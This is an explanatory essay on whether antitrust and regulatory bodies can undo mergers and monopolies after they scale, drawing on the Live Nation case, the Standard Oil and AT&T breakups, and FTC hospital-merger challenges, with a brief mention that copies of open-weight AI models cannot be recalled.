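# Can courts and regulators undo institutional decisions after a technology has scaled?

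## What it means to undo a decision, and why delay makes it harder

Courts and regulators can stop some institutional decisions before they take effect, such as a merger, a charity's conversion into a business, or the sale of a new product. They can also act afterwards, through a reversal, which is any official act that undoes a completed decision in whole or in part. American law allows reversals many years after the decision, but they seldom restore what existed before.

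Timing affects how hard a merger is to undo. In 2017 the tractor maker Deere & Company gave up its plan to buy Precision Planting, a maker of planting equipment, from Monsanto. The Justice Department had at first taken no action on the deal and opened an investigation only after third parties complained, according to the US government's contribution to the OECD's *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022). The two businesses had never combined, so nobody had to separate them.

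Live Nation, a concert promoter, merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010. The combined company controls venues, ticketing and promotion across much of American live music, according to Balls and Strikes' *Donald Trump Really Wanted Your Concert Tickets to Be More Expensive* (2026). The federal case against it began only in 2024 (ArtistDirect, *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement*, 2026). In April 2026 a jury found that the company had illegally monopolized ticketing at major concert venues. A trial on whether to split it could start in February 2027, and Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, expects appeals to run into 2028, 18 years after the merger. Although the case rests on monopoly law and the company's behavior, the breakup that 33 states and Washington, D.C. want would in effect reverse the merger.

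### Four kinds of reversal

Restoration returns things to their state before the decision. For example, a buyer would hand back an acquired company whole, with its staff, products and customers, so that it competes as it used to. Separation is more modest, splitting off a business or an asset without recreating the earlier state. A spin-off of Ticketmaster would be a separation because the company has changed between its 2010 merger and 2027.

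Compensation leaves the decision in place and makes those who gained from it pay. The Live Nation jury found that fans had paid an average of $1.72 too much per ticket, which triples to $5.16 under the Clayton Act. Conduct rules, which lawyers call behavioural remedies, leave ownership unchanged but require the firm to behave differently. One example is a 15 percent cap on Ticketmaster's service fees at amphitheaters that Live Nation owns.

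That cap comes from a settlement that the Justice Department signed in March 2026, one week into the trial, and that a judge has yet to approve. Like most remedies in practice, it combines different measures. Houghton reports that Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, sell 13 venues and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims. The department's guidance has long allowed such combinations. Its *Antitrust Division Policy Guide to Merger Remedies* (2011) covers full unwinding, partial sales and conduct rules, and adds that the department may seek to make a company surrender unlawful profits it would otherwise keep.

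The choice between remedies often depends on how soon each would take effect. The Justice Department argues that its Live Nation settlement helps artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That may well be true, but this argument gets stronger the longer a case has dragged on, regardless of the merits of the weaker remedy.

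### Who can order what

In the United States, the power to reverse a decision depends on the kind of decision, and four bodies of law cover most cases.

| Decision | Who can bring the case | What they must prove | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A merger (Clayton Act, section 7) | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, injured private parties | That its effect may be to lessen competition substantially or tend to create a monopoly | Divestiture (a forced sale or spin-off), conduct rules, damages for private parties |
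| A monopoly (Sherman Act, section 2) | The same, with the FTC acting through its own statute | Monopoly power, plus conduct that shuts out rivals by means other than a better product | Breakup, conduct rules, damages for private parties |
| A transfer or change of use of charitable assets (state law) | Mainly state attorneys general | That the assets are leaving their charitable purpose, or that directors breached their duties | An order blocking or unwinding the transfer, or payment to another charity |
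| The sale of an unsafe product (federal safety laws) | The road-safety agency for vehicles, the Consumer Product Safety Commission for most household goods | A safety defect in a vehicle, or a substantial hazard in a household product | Warnings to owners, repair, replacement or refund |

To break up a company under antitrust law, the Justice Department has to persuade a federal judge. The FTC can do the same or use its own administrative trials, which federal courts then review. Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. Charity law is based on an older idea, the charitable trust, which is the legal duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose.

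When late reversals fail, a lack of legal authority is usually not the reason. Under US merger law, the two federal agencies have no deadline for bringing a claim, and they can sue even if they did not object when the companies gave advance notice of the merger. Once the government has proved a violation, courts are supposed to resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. The American note to the OECD approvingly quotes the Supreme Court's description of divestiture as "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure". It also cites a case against El Paso Natural Gas that took 17 years of litigation and eight trips to the Supreme Court before the company divested anything.

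### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why delay makes a technology harder to control comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In a 1980 book he argued that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

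Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power and the space shuttle. Such projects may be efficient once they are running, but mistakes in them are very expensive. He therefore put less emphasis on predicting harm than on choosing technologies that people can still change. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, raises this point when it applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI.

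Merger law partly addresses the problem of acting before a deal's effects are known. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be" to substantially lessen competition, so the government can win on a prediction. Waiting produces better evidence, but less of it than one might expect, because the company under scrutiny controls part of what the regulator sees. In 1974 the Supreme Court warned that a company could defeat a challenge simply by behaving well while a lawsuit was pending, and it refused to treat the absence of harm so far as a complete defence.

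Edward Parson, a law professor who reviewed four decades of environmental and safety regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, thinks the dilemma is real but doesn't make control hopeless. New technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms, such as emissions from burning fuel, which regulators can understand early. The risks of aviation and nuclear power were harder to understand, but a small number of competent operators could build in layers of precaution. In other cases, such as car pollution, regulation came late but caught up.

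However, most of Parson's examples are successes at controlling what happens next. A rule that makes new cars cleaner does not remove the exhaust that old cars have already emitted, and he accepts that catching up counts as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. He also agrees with Collingridge on the political problem that, by the time regulators act, people have acquired an interest in keeping the technology.

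### Five sources of entrenchment

Entrenchment occurs when people come to depend on a technology or institution in ways that make it hard to change. It has at least five sources, which call for different responses.

Physical or technical integration is the most familiar way that delay makes a decision harder to undo. When the prosthetics maker Ottobock bought its competitor Freedom Innovations in September 2017, the FTC began investigating almost at once. By December it had obtained a hold-separate agreement, which keeps merging businesses apart until a case is decided, and Ottobock had to restore Freedom's services, locations, employees and products. By then, managers at both companies had already told their sales teams that their messaging was aligned. The FTC later ordered the sale of Freedom's entire business, with possible exceptions for some foot products, and approved a buyer in December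 2020. The reversal took more than three years even though the FTC had acted quickly to keep the businesses apart.

A decision can be hard to undo when users depend on the company, even if its assets are easy to separate. ArtistDirect reports that SeatGeek, a rival ticket seller, told the court in the Live Nation case that venues feared losing Live Nation concerts if they left Ticketmaster, and that SeatGeek had offered them "retaliation insurance". SeatGeek has an interest in the outcome, but if it is right, venues that are legally free to leave Ticketmaster may still stay.

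Rivals and staff can also be lost during the delay. A private lawsuit against the door manufacturer Jeld-Wen ended in an order to divest. Before the merger, three vertically integrated companies had competed, each making a key component as well as finished doors. That market no longer existed by the time of the sale. The court was limited to the bidders who were left, and its special master worried that one of them would itself harm competition.

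Undoing an acquisition generally means finding a new buyer for the company, because its former owners have already been paid and may have spent the money. Customers who were overcharged can still get a refund if someone can identify them and calculate what they lost.

The last source of difficulty is that copies of a technology can spread beyond anyone's control. Some AI developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run. A court can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but it has no practical way to collect every copy that other people have already made.

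### Impossible, or too costly?

In *Unscrambling the eggs*, the economists John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti reject the common comparison between breaking up a merged company and unscrambling eggs. They point out that a substantial number of breakups have succeeded, some in antitrust, more in regulated industries, and even more among companies that chose to restructure themselves. The voluntary cases are weaker evidence than the others, since managers who want a spin-off can choose when and where to divide the company, but they still show that large firms can be split up.

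A reversal should be called impossible only if no amount of money or legal authority could achieve it. Nobody can recall every copy of a published file, or stage the concerts that a competing promoter never got to put on in 2015. Most other reversals are possible at some expense, and it matters who bears it. The Supreme Court treats antitrust remedies as protecting the public interest, not the violator's private interest. A company that hurries to integrate while a lawsuit is coming has chosen to make reversal more expensive, and it is hard to see why that should count in its favour. Burdens on patients or users should be weighed differently.

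### Winning the case and undoing the decision

Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1947 that when the government wins in court without effective relief, it "has won a lawsuit and lost a cause". Two decades later, Elzinga (1967) measured how often that happened in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*. He examined 39 merger cases, nearly all of which had ended in a government victory or a settlement, and checked whether the acquired firm had become independent and viable again. He rated the relief successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. Where the government secured some divestiture, it came on average 66 months after the acquisition.

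Elzinga then marked cases down for delay, and only four stayed in the top two groups. In three of those, the government had stopped the merger before it was fully completed, so there was nothing to divest. Delay explains only part of this record. Elzinga's standards were strict, and he lowered a case by one grade if the buyer was one of the country's largest corporations, even if it was new to the industry. Some of the failures also reflect settlements that never required a sale.

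More recent figures are only somewhat better. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) covers all 48 US enforcement actions against completed mergers between 2001 and 2023. In 44 percent of cases, the divested assets had left the market within two to four years. Assets were more likely to survive when the agency had acted quickly, and agencies that waited longer were more likely to settle for conduct rules alone. The slow cases may have been harder from the start, so these patterns do not prove that speed made the difference.

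Selling a business can damage it even without a long delay. Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026), who include FTC economists, studied American grocery stores that chains sold as merger remedies, usually as a condition of merging. Employment at the stores fell by an average of 31 percent over five years, partly because many closed.

A count of court victories would miss all of this. Four facts give a better measure of any attempted reversal, from Standard Oil to OpenAI:

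- the time from the decision to the challenge, and from there to the final remedy
- the kind of remedy obtained
- what could not be restored
- what decided the outcome

The federal government sued Live Nation fourteen years after its merger with Ticketmaster, and two and a half years later the case still has no final remedy. The judge has before him a settlement that leaves Ticketmaster part of Live Nation and a jury verdict that could lead to their separation, but neither can restore the ticketing market of 2010.

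## The breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T

If a judge separates Ticketmaster from Live Nation, the decision will have few precedents among companies of that size. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), the economist Robert Crandall counted 336 civil monopolization cases that the US government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Structural remedies followed in 95 of them, but many of those orders dissolved cartels or trade associations. The best-known breakups of dominant companies are those of Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984. Both split the company along existing internal boundaries, and economists still disagree about what either breakup achieved.

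### Standard Oil: one owner becomes many, with the same shareholders

John D. Rockefeller and his associates founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. It came to dominate American refining, partly through railroad contracts and pipelines that its rivals could not use on equal terms. In 1899 its owners placed the group under one holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which exchanged more than $90 million of its own shares for shares in the operating companies. The Justice Department sued in November 1906. A federal court in St. Louis ruled against the company in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on May 15, 1911.

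The remedy was simple because share ownership was what legally held the group together. The *Supplemental Decree* (1911) of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri barred the New Jersey company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or collecting dividends on them, but allowed it to distribute those shares among its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A shareholder with 1 percent of the parent would receive 1 percent of the parent's stake in each subsidiary. Nobody had to find a buyer, value a refinery or divide a workforce. The breakup produced 34 companies by the usual count, although Crandall counts 38.

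Even so, the Supreme Court softened the order. The lower court had given the group 30 days to comply and banned its companies from interstate trade until they had separated. The justices allowed at least six months and removed the trade ban, because the public might be seriously harmed if such large suppliers stopped selling oil. The country's dependence on Standard Oil limited the pressure that judges were willing to apply, though it did not prevent the breakup.

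The share distribution also left the same people in charge. Rockefeller kept his one-quarter stake in the separated companies, according to SlashGear's *What Happened To Standard Oil, The Once-Largest Oil Company In The World*. The court forbade price agreements, common trustees and transfers of property between potential competitors to try to keep the group from re-forming, but it did not make the large shareholders choose which company to keep.

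Six years later the Federal Trade Commission (1917) investigated gasoline prices, which had risen faster than the cost of production. It found that the Standard companies had divided the country among themselves and were not competing with each other, and that a fairly small group of investors owned most of the shares in each. In the 1920s, according to Time, a Senate committee led by Robert La Follette reported that the companies' sales territories were still almost the same as before the dissolution.

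The order to break up Standard Oil produced ten refining companies that were far apart and had never needed to compete. They were also unequally equipped, because each kept what it had at the split. Standard of California had extensive pipelines and marketing facilities, for example, while Standard of Kansas had none. To compete, a company would have had to invest heavily in a neighbour's territory and take business from a company that its own main shareholders also owned.

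By Crandall's figures, the Standard companies' share of refining barely changed in the eastern states, an old stronghold, from 80 percent in 1911 to 78 percent in 1920. Their combined national share fell from 64 to 50 percent over the same period, but it had already dropped from 82 percent in 1899. New oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had let in competitors such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company before the case was over.

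Crandall therefore thinks the breakup came too late to matter. He compared crude-oil output and prices before and after 1911, allowing for national income, electricity production and the new fields. He found no measurable effect on prices, and output was, if anything, slightly lower than expected.

Crandall's regression is a weak test. It uses at most 29 years of data, only six of them after the breakup and some of those during a world war. It covers crude oil because he lacked annual figures for gasoline and kerosene. Crandall was also a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a breakup order that the government later abandoned. His market-share figures, which come from an older history of the industry, are more persuasive.

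### Taking AT&T apart

AT&T ran the Bell System, which in 1974 had a million employees and revenue equal to 1.7 percent of US economic output. It had more than 85 percent of local telephone service, 85 percent of long-distance service and 82 percent of the telephone equipment market, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). The local lines mattered most because a rival long-distance carrier could reach customers only through Bell's local exchanges, and a rival manufacturer's equipment was useless unless Bell agreed to connect it.

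The government had already tried conduct rules. It sued AT&T in 1949 and settled in 1956 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. AT&T had to license its existing patents and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications, but it kept the whole Bell System. In 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, began to let in long-distance competitors. In the mid-1970s it tried to keep one of them, MCI, out of ordinary long-distance calling, but the courts overruled it.

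On November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued again. It accused AT&T of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and other companies' equipment, and of steering the local companies' purchases to Western Electric, its own manufacturer. The trial did not begin until 1981. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle. AT&T's directors authorized negotiations by the end of that year, and on January 8, 1982, the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

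On the same day, the department dropped a monopoly case against IBM that it had filed in 1969. Crandall notes that by then IBM no longer sold any product it had offered when the case began. The AT&T case began only five years later, in 1974, but local telephone lines were still the bottleneck they had been then.

Judge Harold Greene had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, and he received more than 600 comments on it, as he recorded in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. He entered the final order on August 24, 1982. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) gave AT&T six months to submit a plan and 18 months to complete four steps:

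1. Give the local companies enough facilities, staff, systems and technical information to run local service without AT&T.
2. Within each local company, separate the equipment, staff and accounts for local service from those for long distance and for customers' telephones.
3. End the contracts that tied the local companies to AT&T and Western Electric.
4. Distribute shares in the local companies to AT&T's shareholders.

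The order also gave equipment used by both AT&T and the local companies to whichever side used it more, and the other side could lease it but not own it jointly. The local companies had to start with debt ratios of about 45 percent, so AT&T could not load them with its debt. Until September 1987, they could also get priority support from AT&T's laboratories and factories.

AT&T completed the separation on January 1, 1984, a little over nine years after the lawsuit began. Its 22 local companies became seven regional ones, which the press called the Baby Bells.

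| | Regional companies | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Received or kept | Calls within local exchange areas, connections to long-distance carriers, printed directories | Long-distance service, Western Electric, Bell Laboratories |
| Could not do | Offer long-distance or information services, or manufacture telephone equipment | Buy back any local company, or (for at least seven years) publish electronically over its own lines |

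Changing the ownership alone would not have put rival carriers on an equal footing, because Bell's engineers had built the network around AT&T. The decree therefore added a conduct rule, equal access, which required the regional companies to offer every long-distance carrier connections of the same type and quality as AT&T's. They had to start by September 1984, cover a third of their lines by September 1985, and cover every exchange where a carrier asked for it by September 1986. To get an exemption for older switches or small exchanges, they had to prove that the costs clearly outweighed the benefits.

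Equal access let customers choose a long-distance carrier once and then dial without an access code. It also required carriers to pay the same charge per unit of traffic until 1991. AT&T's switches were already close to the local exchanges, so a rival within five miles of an AT&T switch paid as if it were in the same place. Where a regional company could not yet provide an equal connection, it had to charge less for the inferior one. A regional company that handled AT&T's billing had to print a notice on the bill saying that the two companies were not affiliated.

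### What made the splits feasible

AT&T was easier to divide than its size suggests. The local companies were already separate corporations with their own territories, and state commissions regulated them separately. Most of the difficult work was in separating local and long-distance operations where they shared buildings, switches and staff.

AT&T's consent made that detailed work possible. The company drew up the reorganization plan itself, and it knew far better than any judge which switches served which customers. It also stood to gain from settling, because the 1982 order cancelled the entire 1956 decree, which had kept it out of the computer business. Watzinger and Schnitzer mention that exclusion as a possible motive.

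The court split Standard Oil without its consent but left each subsidiary as it was. Courts could also divide the operations within a business, as they did with American Tobacco, another trust that the Supreme Court ruled against in 1911. A lower court divided its brands and factories, giving most cigarette production to three companies, and allowed only about three months for the change. Large shareholders again kept important positions in all three. Crandall cites a study which found that the main cigarette companies' average profit rate from 1912 to 1949 was about the same as the trust's had been, which suggests that even a quick and complete separation can leave a market with little price competition.

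Neither the breakup of Standard Oil nor that of AT&T restored the competitors each company had absorbed. Standard Oil had bought many rival refiners, but the court made the new companies out of its existing subsidiaries. Independent telephone companies had competed with Bell in many cities after its original patents expired in 1893, and many later sold out to AT&T. When the regional companies were separated from AT&T in 1984, each began with a near-monopoly of local service in its own territory.

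Splitting AT&T also committed the court to years of supervision. The decree was based on stable boundaries between local calls, long-distance calls and information services, but technology kept moving them. According to Crandall, the companies filed 35 to 40 exemption requests a year in the first eight years, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. In its *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree*, the Justice Department eventually asked the court to let one regional company, Ameritech, try long-distance service in a limited area. Congress ended the decree in 1996.

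### Innovation after the breakups

Many people in 1984 feared for Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer studied the breakup's effect on innovation by comparing patents in two sets of technologies. The first contained 232 groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974. The second contained 6,144 groups from the same branches of technology in which Bell had not been active. If the breakup increased innovation in telecommunications in particular, patenting in the first set should have risen relative to the second after the announcement in 1982.

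Patenting in Bell's fields and in the comparison set had moved together through the 1970s, including the years after the lawsuit began. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison set (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). This came to about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all US patents granted to American inventors. Average patent quality did not fall.

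Other companies produced the increase. Nearly two thirds of it came from firms that had held patents before, which suggests that capable competitors had been waiting for access to the market. Bell's successors filed an estimated 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have filed without the breakup, a drop of 24 percent, but about 16 more a year of the kind that later inventors cite most. These estimates compare Bell's successors with a combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's patent record before the breakup.

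Patent counts can rise simply because companies become keener to patent, as they might have after a new federal appeals court for patent cases opened in 1982. So Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at research spending by 78 companies outside the Bell System. In telecommunications, it rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales in 1983, while it changed much less in related industries. The increase in patents also held when they removed software and data-processing patents (it was then 16 percent), and when they used foreign telephone companies' patents to decide which technologies counted as telecommunications.

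The study is the best evidence that either breakup did any good, but some inventors may have moved into telecommunications from the very fields it uses for comparison, which would exaggerate the gain to the country as a whole. The regional companies also became independent at the same time as rival carriers gained equal access and AT&T became free to enter computing, so the patent figures measure only the combined effect of these changes.

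Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the analysis for Standard Oil and found a 15 percent increase in oil-related patents after 1911, relative to similar technologies. They argue that unrelated shocks would be unlikely to produce the same pattern twice. This result is less convincing than the one for Bell. Early patent records seldom name the owner, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil technologies from patents filed between 1931 and 1940. Fields that grew after the breakup were therefore more likely to count as oil technologies. The car boom of the 1910s could also have drawn inventors into oil even without the breakup.

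### Long-distance prices and the case for a simpler rule

Long-distance calls became cheaper after 1984, and competition among carriers grew quickly. Even Crandall finds good evidence that the AT&T breakup increased competition and lowered prices, the only such case in his 2001 survey. Crandall (2007), *The AT&T Divestiture*, reports no evidence of lower prices or higher output in 18 of 19 decrees.

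Competition caused only part of the fall in long-distance prices. For decades regulators had made long-distance callers pay part of the cost of local networks, which kept local bills low and long-distance prices far above the cost of providing a call. From the mid-1980s the FCC moved some of that cost onto a fixed monthly charge for each telephone line, which would have lowered long-distance prices even if AT&T had not been broken up. Better transmission technology, most clearly fiber optics, was also reducing costs, although competition may have sped up its adoption.

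Crandall's main objection to the AT&T breakup is that it was unnecessary. He argues that equal access, a conduct rule, produced the benefits credited to the breakup, and that the FCC could have required it ten years earlier without the disruption of dividing the company.

His own history of the FCC makes this hard to accept. He writes that the commission lost control of its attempt to open the market, tried to block MCI, and then failed to regulate the connections between carriers. Equal access in 1974 would have required AT&T's local companies to help AT&T's competitors in thousands of exchanges, under a regulator that had already failed to make them do so. After 1984 the regional companies had no long-distance business to protect.

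Equipment purchases support the same conclusion. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, according to figures that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite. Equal access for long-distance carriers cannot explain that change. Ownership was not the only thing that changed, because the decree also required the regional companies to treat all suppliers fairly. But such a rule is much easier to enforce on a company that no longer owns the favoured supplier.

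Some of the gains went abroad. In 1978 the United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment. Ten years later, according to a government report that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote, it had a $2.6 billion deficit, as the regional companies and other buyers turned to foreign manufacturers. This may have benefited American customers, but it did not benefit Western Electric's workers.

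### The pieces recombine

Many of the separated companies later merged with each other. Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon and Standard Oil of New York became Mobil, and they merged in 1999, 88 years after the Supreme Court's decision. Chevron combines the old Standard companies of California and Kentucky, and BP bought control of Standard Oil of Ohio.

The Bell companies recombined much faster. The decree had forbidden AT&T to buy any of them back, but that ban ended with the decree in 1996. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought two other regional companies, Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, became Verizon in 2000, and bought MCI in 2006. By the end of 2006, three companies owned the original seven regional companies.

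A breakup is useful if the companies compete, or stop excluding others, while they are apart, so these mergers do not prove that the breakups failed. The 1999 merger is almost no evidence of whether the 1911 order worked. By this test, Standard Oil's worst period was the first decade after the order, when the companies were legally separate but had the same owners and kept to their old territories.

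AT&T and its former local companies stayed apart for 21 years. The increase in patenting appeared within the first few years and had not faded by 1990, when Watzinger and Schnitzer's data end. By 2005, mobile phones and cable companies gave many households another way to make a call, so the new AT&T did not control access to customers as the old one had.

One drawback of the mergers was that MCI, which had fought for years to compete with the Bell System, became part of a company descended from it. No court order from 1982 could have prevented that indefinitely, because Congress could replace the decree and later regulators could approve the mergers.

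## Hospital mergers challenged after closing

Courts divided Standard Oil and AT&T after the companies had dominated their industries for decades. Two American health-care deals suggest that a merger between much smaller organizations is easier to undo if someone sues soon after it closes. The FTC challenged a hospital merger near Chicago four years after it closed, won the case, and then let the hospitals stay together. In Idaho, it challenged a hospital system's purchase of a doctors' practice within three months, and a court ordered the two to separate, though the practice survived for less than seven years afterwards.

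### Midnight mergers

Until the late 1970s, companies did not have to notify the government before they merged. Companies with a legally doubtful deal did best to close it quickly and quietly and then drag out the lawsuit, because once the businesses had combined, the government would probably settle for the sale of a token part. Steven Cernak, an antitrust lawyer, describes these "midnight mergers" in a 2020 paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group.

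The El Paso Natural Gas case shows how well delay could work. The company, which supplied gas to California, bought Pacific Northwest, a pipeline operator that had tried to sell gas there too. The Supreme Court ruled against the purchase in 1964, but the parties kept fighting over the terms of the divestiture. The litigation lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court eight times. In its note to the OECD, the US government describes the case as fairly typical of the period.

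Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a deal above a certain size must now notify the FTC and the Justice Department, hand over documents and wait before closing. The agencies finish most reviews within 30 days. In fiscal year 2018, by Cernak's figures, they asked for more information about only 2.2 percent of more than 2,000 notified deals. If the agencies object to a deal, they can go to court while the companies are still separate, so they don't have to break up a merged company if they win.

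The Act left the agencies free to sue after a merger closed, as the FTC did over Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Most small deals require no notice, and in 2001 the size threshold for notice rose from $15 million to $50 million. Over the next eleven years the agencies challenged more than 30 completed mergers, according to *Investigating Consummated Mergers* (Ginensky, 2012).

J. Thomas Rosch, then an FTC commissioner, estimated that investigating a completed merger took twice as long as investigating a proposed one, partly because the staff had no deadline. Companies that have already combined have more to lose, so they are more willing to fight a challenge. Between March 2009 and March 2012, four of nine challenges to completed mergers went to litigation, compared with six of 39 challenges to proposed ones.

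| | Evanston and Highland Park | St. Luke's and Saltzer |
|---|---|---|
| Deal closed | January 1, 2000 | December 31, 2012 |
| FTC sued | February 2004 | March 2013 |
| A judge ordered a sale | October 2005 | January 2014 |
| Last ruling on whether to require a sale | April 2008: no sale | February 2015: sale upheld |
| Court approved the separation | Never | May 2017 |

### Price rises on Chicago's North Shore

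Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a nonprofit, ran two hospitals in the wealthy suburbs north of Chicago. Highland Park Hospital was about 14 miles up the Lake Michigan shore from the larger one. The Chicago area had about 100 hospitals, but no others were in the triangle formed by these three. Location mattered because private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals, and an insurer can hold out for a lower price only if it could leave the hospital out of its network. To do that, it needs another hospital nearby that its members will accept.

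A year before Evanston merged with Highland Park, its representatives described the merger as a chance not to "compete with self" in the towns the hospitals served, according to the FTC's main opinion in the case, *In the Matter of Evanston Northwestern Healthcare Corporation* (Majoras, 2007). Ten months after the merger, Evanston's chief executive, Mark Neaman, reported about $24 million in extra revenue, mostly from renegotiated insurance contracts. He wrote that neither hospital could have achieved this alone.

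Nobody disputed that prices had risen sharply. Deborah Haas-Wilson, the FTC staff's economist, found that the average price per patient case rose 30 percent between 1998 and 2002. Jonathan Baker, Evanston's economist, found a rise of 42 percent for four large insurers between 1998 and 2003. Other hospitals were also raising prices, so both economists compared Evanston with control groups of hospitals. After they allowed for the most likely innocent explanations, a substantial part of the increase remained.

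The insurers' accounts help explain why they paid. Private Healthcare Systems, which assembles hospital networks for insurers, had usually faced increases of 4 to 8 percent at each renegotiation. After the merger it accepted an increase of about 60 percent, because its customers said they could not sell health plans without these hospitals. Another insurer, One Health, refused Evanston's terms and let its contract lapse in August 2000. It still had six other hospitals in the area, but customers complained and members left, and within months it agreed to increases similar to those it had rejected.

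One Health's retreat suggests, but doesn't prove, that Evanston gained power by merging with Highland Park. Majoras gave the testimony of One Health's negotiator only a little weight because the negotiator had said too little about how easily one hospital could replace the other. The executives' documents and the comparisons with other hospitals mattered more to the case.

Evanston's main defence was that it had been charging too little before the merger. It said that while preparing for the merger, it had learned of Highland Park's higher rates and realized that its own contracts were out of date. The FTC rejected this as an explanation for the whole price increase. In a later private lawsuit, however, a federal judge found enough evidence on each side to leave the question to a jury (Chang, 2023, *In re Northshore University HealthSystem Antitrust Litigation*).

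### Why the FTC let the merger stand

An administrative judge at the FTC ordered Evanston to sell Highland Park within 180 days. In 2007 all five commissioners agreed that the merger was illegal, but they cancelled the order to sell. By then Evanston had run the three hospitals as one organization for seven years.

The commissioners worried most about heart patients. Evanston had started a cardiac surgery program at Highland Park since the merger. Even the FTC staff's medical expert was unsure whether Highland Park alone would have enough patients to sustain the program. If it closed, the hospital would have to send emergency patients elsewhere. It might also have to stop some planned heart procedures, which need a surgical team on hand in case of complications.

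Evanston had also installed a new medical records system for about $14 million. Majoras considered making Evanston share the system with Highland Park temporarily after a sale, but feared that switching software later would disrupt patient care.

She accepted that Highland Park could have made most of its improvements without the merger. The FTC therefore did not count them in the merger's favour when it decided whether the merger was legal, but it did count them when it chose the remedy. The FTC's staff had suggested a compromise in which Evanston would sell the hospital, help it keep the surgery program and give employees incentives to move with it. This might have failed because the number of patients was so uncertain, but it would have tested whether a sale was really too dangerous.

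The FTC gave a further reason the following year, when it settled the details of the remedy. In *Opinion of the Commission on Remedy*, Rosch (2008) wrote that Evanston had no warning of a challenge when it closed the deal and built up the surgery program. A company that closes a deal while the FTC is investigating does so "at its peril", he wrote, and cannot expect later improvements to protect it. He contrasted Evanston with Chicago Bridge & Iron, which had bought a competitor after the FTC told it of serious concerns. Ginensky reports that the FTC made Chicago Bridge create a division able to compete on its own and then sell it.

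The rule reasonably treats a company more harshly once it has been warned, but it also meant that the FTC's own delay helped Evanston. If the agency had begun investigating in 1999, Evanston would have invested in the same surgery program at its own risk.

Cernak argues that if agencies often reopen old deals, companies will hold back from improving what they buy, for fear of having to sell it cheaply later. The Evanston decision gave companies a reason to make improvements, at least until an investigation starts, because a forced sale is less likely when patients rely on those improvements. Rosch tried to limit this incentive by stressing that ordinary integration would almost never be enough to avoid a sale.

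### Two negotiating teams, one owner

The FTC let Evanston keep Highland Park but required it to bargain with insurers through two separate teams, one for Highland Park and one for its original two hospitals. Evanston had proposed this arrangement. Under the final order, an insurer would negotiate with each team unless it specifically chose a joint deal. Evanston could not make a contract for one team's hospitals depend on a contract for the other's. It also had to let insurers reopen their existing contracts.

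The FTC tried to stop Evanston from getting around the separate bargaining requirement in several ways. It barred the two teams from joint negotiations so that neither could learn the other's prices there. Evanston's central contracts office could see both sets of terms but could not pass them between the teams. Evanston wanted to separate the bargaining only for inpatient care. Rosch rejected that because insurers buy inpatient and outpatient care together and trade one price off against the other.

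Separate negotiating teams would still work for the same owner. If Highland Park's team demanded too much and an insurer dropped the hospital, some of its patients would go to Evanston's other hospitals, so the owner would keep part of the business. An independent Highland Park would lose all of it, so it would have a stronger reason to lower its price. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, compares the arrangement to two children who sell sweets separately but have agreed to share the takings. The post explains a paper by the economists Gautam Gowrisankaran, Aviv Nevo and Robert Town, who modelled how hospitals and insurers bargain.

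The FTC added arbitration to deal with this problem. If an insurer and one of the teams could not agree, they would first try mediation. Each would then submit a final offer, and an arbitrator would have to choose one of the two. The loser would normally pay the costs. This gives both sides a reason to make a moderate offer, since the arbitrator is likely to reject an extreme one.

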